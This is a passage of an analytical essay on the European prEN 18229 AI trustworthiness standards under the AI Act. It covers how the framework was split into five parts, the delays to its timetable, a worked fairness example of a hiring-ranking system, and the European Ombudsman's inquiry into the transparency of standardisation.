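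WG 4 first planned a single, broad document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the project from April 2024 and describes general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular sectors. JTC 21 sent a provisional draft to the Commission in February 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). By May, according to DIN, WG 4 had moved accuracy and robustness into a second part. In December 2025 the document still had two parts, and WG 4 hoped to send both to enquiry in January and February 2026.

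It missed those dates and divided the work further. A listing from the Serbian standards institute, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows a third part in March that covered transparency and human oversight together. Human oversight became a project of its own on 29 May, according to DIN, and the German catalogue dates the separate projects on accuracy and robustness from 4 August. The series now looks like this:

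| Part | Subject | AI Act article | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | 12 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | 13 | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | 14 | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | 15 | No draft in the German catalogue |
| 5 | Robustness | 15 | No draft in the German catalogue |

The part numbers can be confusing because DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes transparency and the Luxembourg overview uses the new title. German drafts are usually dated the month after they appear. For instance, the draft on human oversight came out on 7 August as the September edition, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Public comment on transparency should therefore begin in Germany around December 2026.

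In his latest proposal, Panai argues that the division would benefit small companies, because a firm with a narrow application could show conformity with only the one or two parts relevant to it. This is not very convincing, since the Act applies all of these requirements to every high-risk system. A small company that makes software for sorting job applications can't meet the logging requirement and ignore the one on accuracy. A better argument for five parts is speed, since logging is relatively easy to specify and no longer has to wait until experts agree on how to measure robustness.

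Under Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider decides which events to log based on how the system could cause harm. An event can also be something that should have happened but did not, such as a missing alarm. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features must meet extra requirements, such as recording when they were in use, which database they searched and who reviewed the results.

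Panai's procedure for tracing responsibility needs logs, because without them an investigator would have little evidence.

Part 1 also refers to three other standards for some of its requirements, so a provider who wants to apply it in full will need all of them. They cover quality management, risk management and the technical side of logging. The quality management standard was out by July 2026, but the Luxembourg overview still listed the other two as under development.

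The AI Act's timetable has moved because of such delays. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making their start depend on whether standards and other support were available. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

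WG 4 therefore has about a year until the first deadline. After each enquiry it must deal with the comments, the national bodies must approve the final text, and the Commission must cite it in the Official Journal. CEN's catalogue forecasts publication of Part 1 for the end of May 2027, which would leave six months. Such forecasts are rough, and the one for EN 18274 was about a year too late. Logging, transparency and human oversight have a reasonable chance of being ready. Accuracy and robustness probably won't be, unless the group can reuse most of what it wrote for the old second part. If they aren't ready, providers would have to find another way to show they comply with Article 15.

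## Whether standards can settle ethical questions

Panai writes standards, and he tells companies that following them and the law does not make a system ethically acceptable. He told Byford that this is because of how rules are worded.

### Ethics in adjectives

Panai finds the ethics of a rule in its adjectives and adverbs, such as "acceptable" and "sufficient" in the AI Act. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable, Article 10 calls for "sufficiently representative" data, and Article 15 for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act doesn't attach a number to any of these words. Panai thinks there will never be a universal one, and that anyone who tries to fix one risks a big mistake. A company therefore has to bring together a board of competent people to decide the threshold for the particular system they are considering.

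According to the adapted line from Kant, procedures without ethicists are mere intellectual play. A procedure can require a company to reduce a risk to an acceptable level, but somebody who knows the case has to say what that level is.

It is less clear what the board members should be competent in. It can't be moral judgement, since Panai claims no advantage there even for ethicists. He probably means that they should understand the system and know how to deliberate. This would make their decision better informed, but it does not explain why the people it affects should accept it.

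Panai claims more for standards in his latest fellowship proposal, on his StandICT.eu profile. He writes that the trustworthiness framework, the five-part prEN 18229 series, makes accountability "enforceable rather than aspirational" and gives regulators and civil society "a verifiable benchmark". The difference may partly reflect his audience, since applicants for funding tend to describe their work generously. But if nobody can fix the threshold in advance, it is unclear what an inspector would verify.

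### A system that ranks job applicants

A hypothetical software company sells a system that ranks job applicants and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The AI Act treats such systems as high-risk, so the company wants to rely on the prEN 18229 series once the series has legal effect.

A standard can require this company's system to keep logs, so that an investigator can find out when it ranked an applicant and whether the recruiter changed the result. The standard can also require that the recruiter be able to override the ranking, and that the company test the system on different groups and give the error rates to the employers who buy it. An inspector can check all of this without a moral theory. However, while a standard can ensure that the override works, it cannot ensure that a recruiter with 400 applications to review in one afternoon will use it.

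Suppose the tests show that the system wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants under 50 and 16% of suitable applicants over 50. If 400 suitable people over 50 apply, it rejects 64 of them, 24 more than it would at the younger group's rate. Even if the logs are perfect, somebody still has to decide whether a gap of six percentage points is acceptable. The company could narrow the gap by passing more applicants to the recruiter, who would then have less time for each one.

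There is also more than one gap to measure. Suppose the company repairs the system so that it passes 90% of suitable applicants in both groups. The job needs experience, so a larger share of the older applicants are suitable:

| | Over 50 | Under 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants who pass | 45 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Unsuitable applicants who pass | 5 | 2 |
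| Share of those passed who are suitable | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an unsuitable applicant passes | 10% | 2.5% |

Suitable applicants in both groups now have the same chance of getting through, and a recommendation is equally reliable for both. But an unsuitable older applicant is four times as likely to get through as an unsuitable younger one. If the company equalises those rates, one of the other two measures becomes unequal. This conflict is mathematical and remains as long as the groups differ in this way and the system sometimes passes unsuitable people. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most before setting a threshold.

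A fixed threshold can also mislead. In 1978 American regulators adopted a rule of thumb for race and sex that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a regulator applied this rule to age here, the repaired system would fail badly because it passes 20% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones, even though suitable applicants do equally well in both groups. Panai warns about this kind of mistake. The rule is still useful for deciding when to investigate.

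So Panai's two claims are consistent if the benchmark is meant to establish accountability, but not if it is meant to show that the system is acceptable. An inspector can verify who chose the threshold, what evidence they had and whether the system stays within it, but a board could keep excellent records of a decision to tolerate a gap of 20 points. Some objections might not concern any requirement. If the system made 2,000 people each record a forty-minute video for three jobs, it would violate Panai's principle about stealing people's time without breaking a technical rule.

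### Why the committees leave the threshold open

Panai's former doctoral student Alessio Tartaro reaches a similar conclusion in the fifth chapter of the Sassari thesis, "What standards can't do". He argues that technical standards cannot provide the technical means to implement requirements that are vague and contestable. A requirement is vague if it has no sharp boundary, as with "sufficiently representative" data. It is contestable if people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what would satisfy it. A committee can deal with vagueness by choosing a boundary. But if the requirement is contestable, choosing a boundary means taking a side, and technical expertise gives the committee no special authority to do that.

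Tartaro's main example is residual risk, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions. Tartaro describes how hard it is to establish universal metrics for an acceptable amount, and how much room this leaves for subjective interpretation. The problem is greatest with fundamental rights, for which Tartaro finds no objective and generally accepted method of measuring risk. Conformity assessment, the procedure for checking a system against the requirements, also involves value-laden questions that people have to answer. This matters in the hiring case because the AI Act lets the provider of such a system carry out the assessment itself, so the provider decides whatever the standard leaves open.

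Standards have a clearer role where the open question is technical. Tartaro writes, for instance, that logging protocols and companies' log retention periods need further specification and standardisation. A committee of engineers is well suited to that work.

Panai co-supervised Tartaro's thesis and employed Tartaro, so Tartaro's agreement with him is not independent support. Mélanie Gornet's doctorate at Télécom Paris is better evidence because it comes from outside that circle. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025) compares ethics charters, the AI Act and technical standards as three layers of European rules. It includes a quantitative analysis of 436 charters and interviews with JTC 21 experts about how they draft and negotiate the standards for the Act.

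The experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could pay for it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they struggled to find the time and money. The Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were also under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet concludes that standards bodies cautiously avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts general. The standards then return to the language of the charters, without enough detail for a company to put the principles into practice. Gornet thought that the trustworthiness framework, the main standard for complying with the Act, risked largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements.

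Gornet's warning was about an unfinished document. Gornet wrote the thesis in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, before Panai's working group had divided the framework into five parts. The draft on logging is now more specific than a reader of the warning would expect. The part on accuracy is a better test of the warning, because a limit on the acceptable gap between older and younger applicants would probably belong there, but that part is among the least advanced.

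Gornet and Tartaro explain the committees' vagueness differently, and what could be done about it depends on the explanation. If committees are vague because they are cautious and short of time, more money and narrower subjects should help. Gornet proposes standards for particular uses, with requirements that depend on the technology and the context. A standard for hiring software could specify the groups to test, the minimum sample, the error rates to report and even the maximum gap between groups. This is compatible with Panai's argument, since a number for hiring software would not be universal. But Tartaro's objection would still apply to the maximum gap, because someone would have to choose it and others could reasonably reject the choice.

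Harmonised standards are poorly suited to requiring Panai's own solution, a board of competent people. The European Commission will assess the AI standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should let people verify compliance objectively. It should avoid unsuitable repetition of the law, which Gornet feared. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company. A company would therefore need another reason to set up such a board, perhaps because it had chosen to follow EN 18274, the standard for AI ethicists.

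### Who makes the choices

If a committee did set the maximum gap, it would be deciding how much unequal treatment job applicants have to put up with, and they would have good reason to ask who was on it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, made a broader version of this argument in a July 2025 complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group said that the Commission was not making AI standardisation transparent or balanced enough and that large technology companies dominated it. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and it wanted consultants to declare their interests and clients.

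The demand that consultants name the clients they represent could be awkward for Panai, who leads one of the working groups and promises companies the discretion of a psychologist. He may not represent any client there, but outsiders cannot check. Disclosure is otherwise easy for him, because his consultancy and his association are public knowledge.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. This is close to Panai's point about adjectives, but she wanted to know how the public could see who was making such choices, whereas Panai wants competent people to make them.

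The Commission replied in February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the work closely and said seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. They explain the law and warn of problems but do not draft the standards. In February 2025 the Commission had also reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. It said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that met its legal objectives.

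On the range of experts, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the claim that industry has an overwhelming majority, because "independents" could include consultants whose clients are AI companies, and a count of people does not measure influence. Gornet's interviews suggest that a company team can do far more than an academic who attends between lectures. The public can't examine the results because they are on an online platform that requires a login.

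The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems and much of the technical knowledge. That is a good argument for letting people with interests take part, but a weak one for leaving their interests undisclosed. The Commission said it did not hold information about experts' interests, since the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission added that publishing preparatory documents would harm the two organisations' commercial interests, and that drafts are not yet part of EU law.

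Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the EU Court of Justice had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal powers to demand more openness.

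On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether large companies have too much influence inside JTC 21.

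### What standards do well

Even so, a company that sells hiring software is much better off with standards, mainly because they provide legal certainty. With a harmonised standard, the company knows in advance which tests to run and which records to keep, instead of having to guess what level of accuracy an authority will consider appropriate and defend the guess afterwards. Although a rejected applicant could still sue under equality law, this certainty covers much of the compliance work.

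Small firms gain most from this. Tartaro cites an estimate that compliance can cost up to 400,000 euros for a high-risk system, which a large supplier can absorb but a start-up often can't. In his StandICT proposal, Panai expects a single route to compliance to replace expensive legal assessments in each member state. He somewhat overstates the saving, because the Act is the same law throughout the EU, but national authorities could still interpret its adjectives differently. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in European standardisation, leads the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management and quality management. It would be unlikely to take on that work if it thought standards helped only large companies.

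Panai also mentions a shared technical vocabulary, which is an important benefit. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because "risk" has fundamentally different meanings in the standard and the Act. A company could have followed the standard carefully and still managed the wrong kind of risk. In the hiring case, common definitions would let an employer compare two suppliers' error rates and let a trade union see the six-point gap and argue that it was too large.
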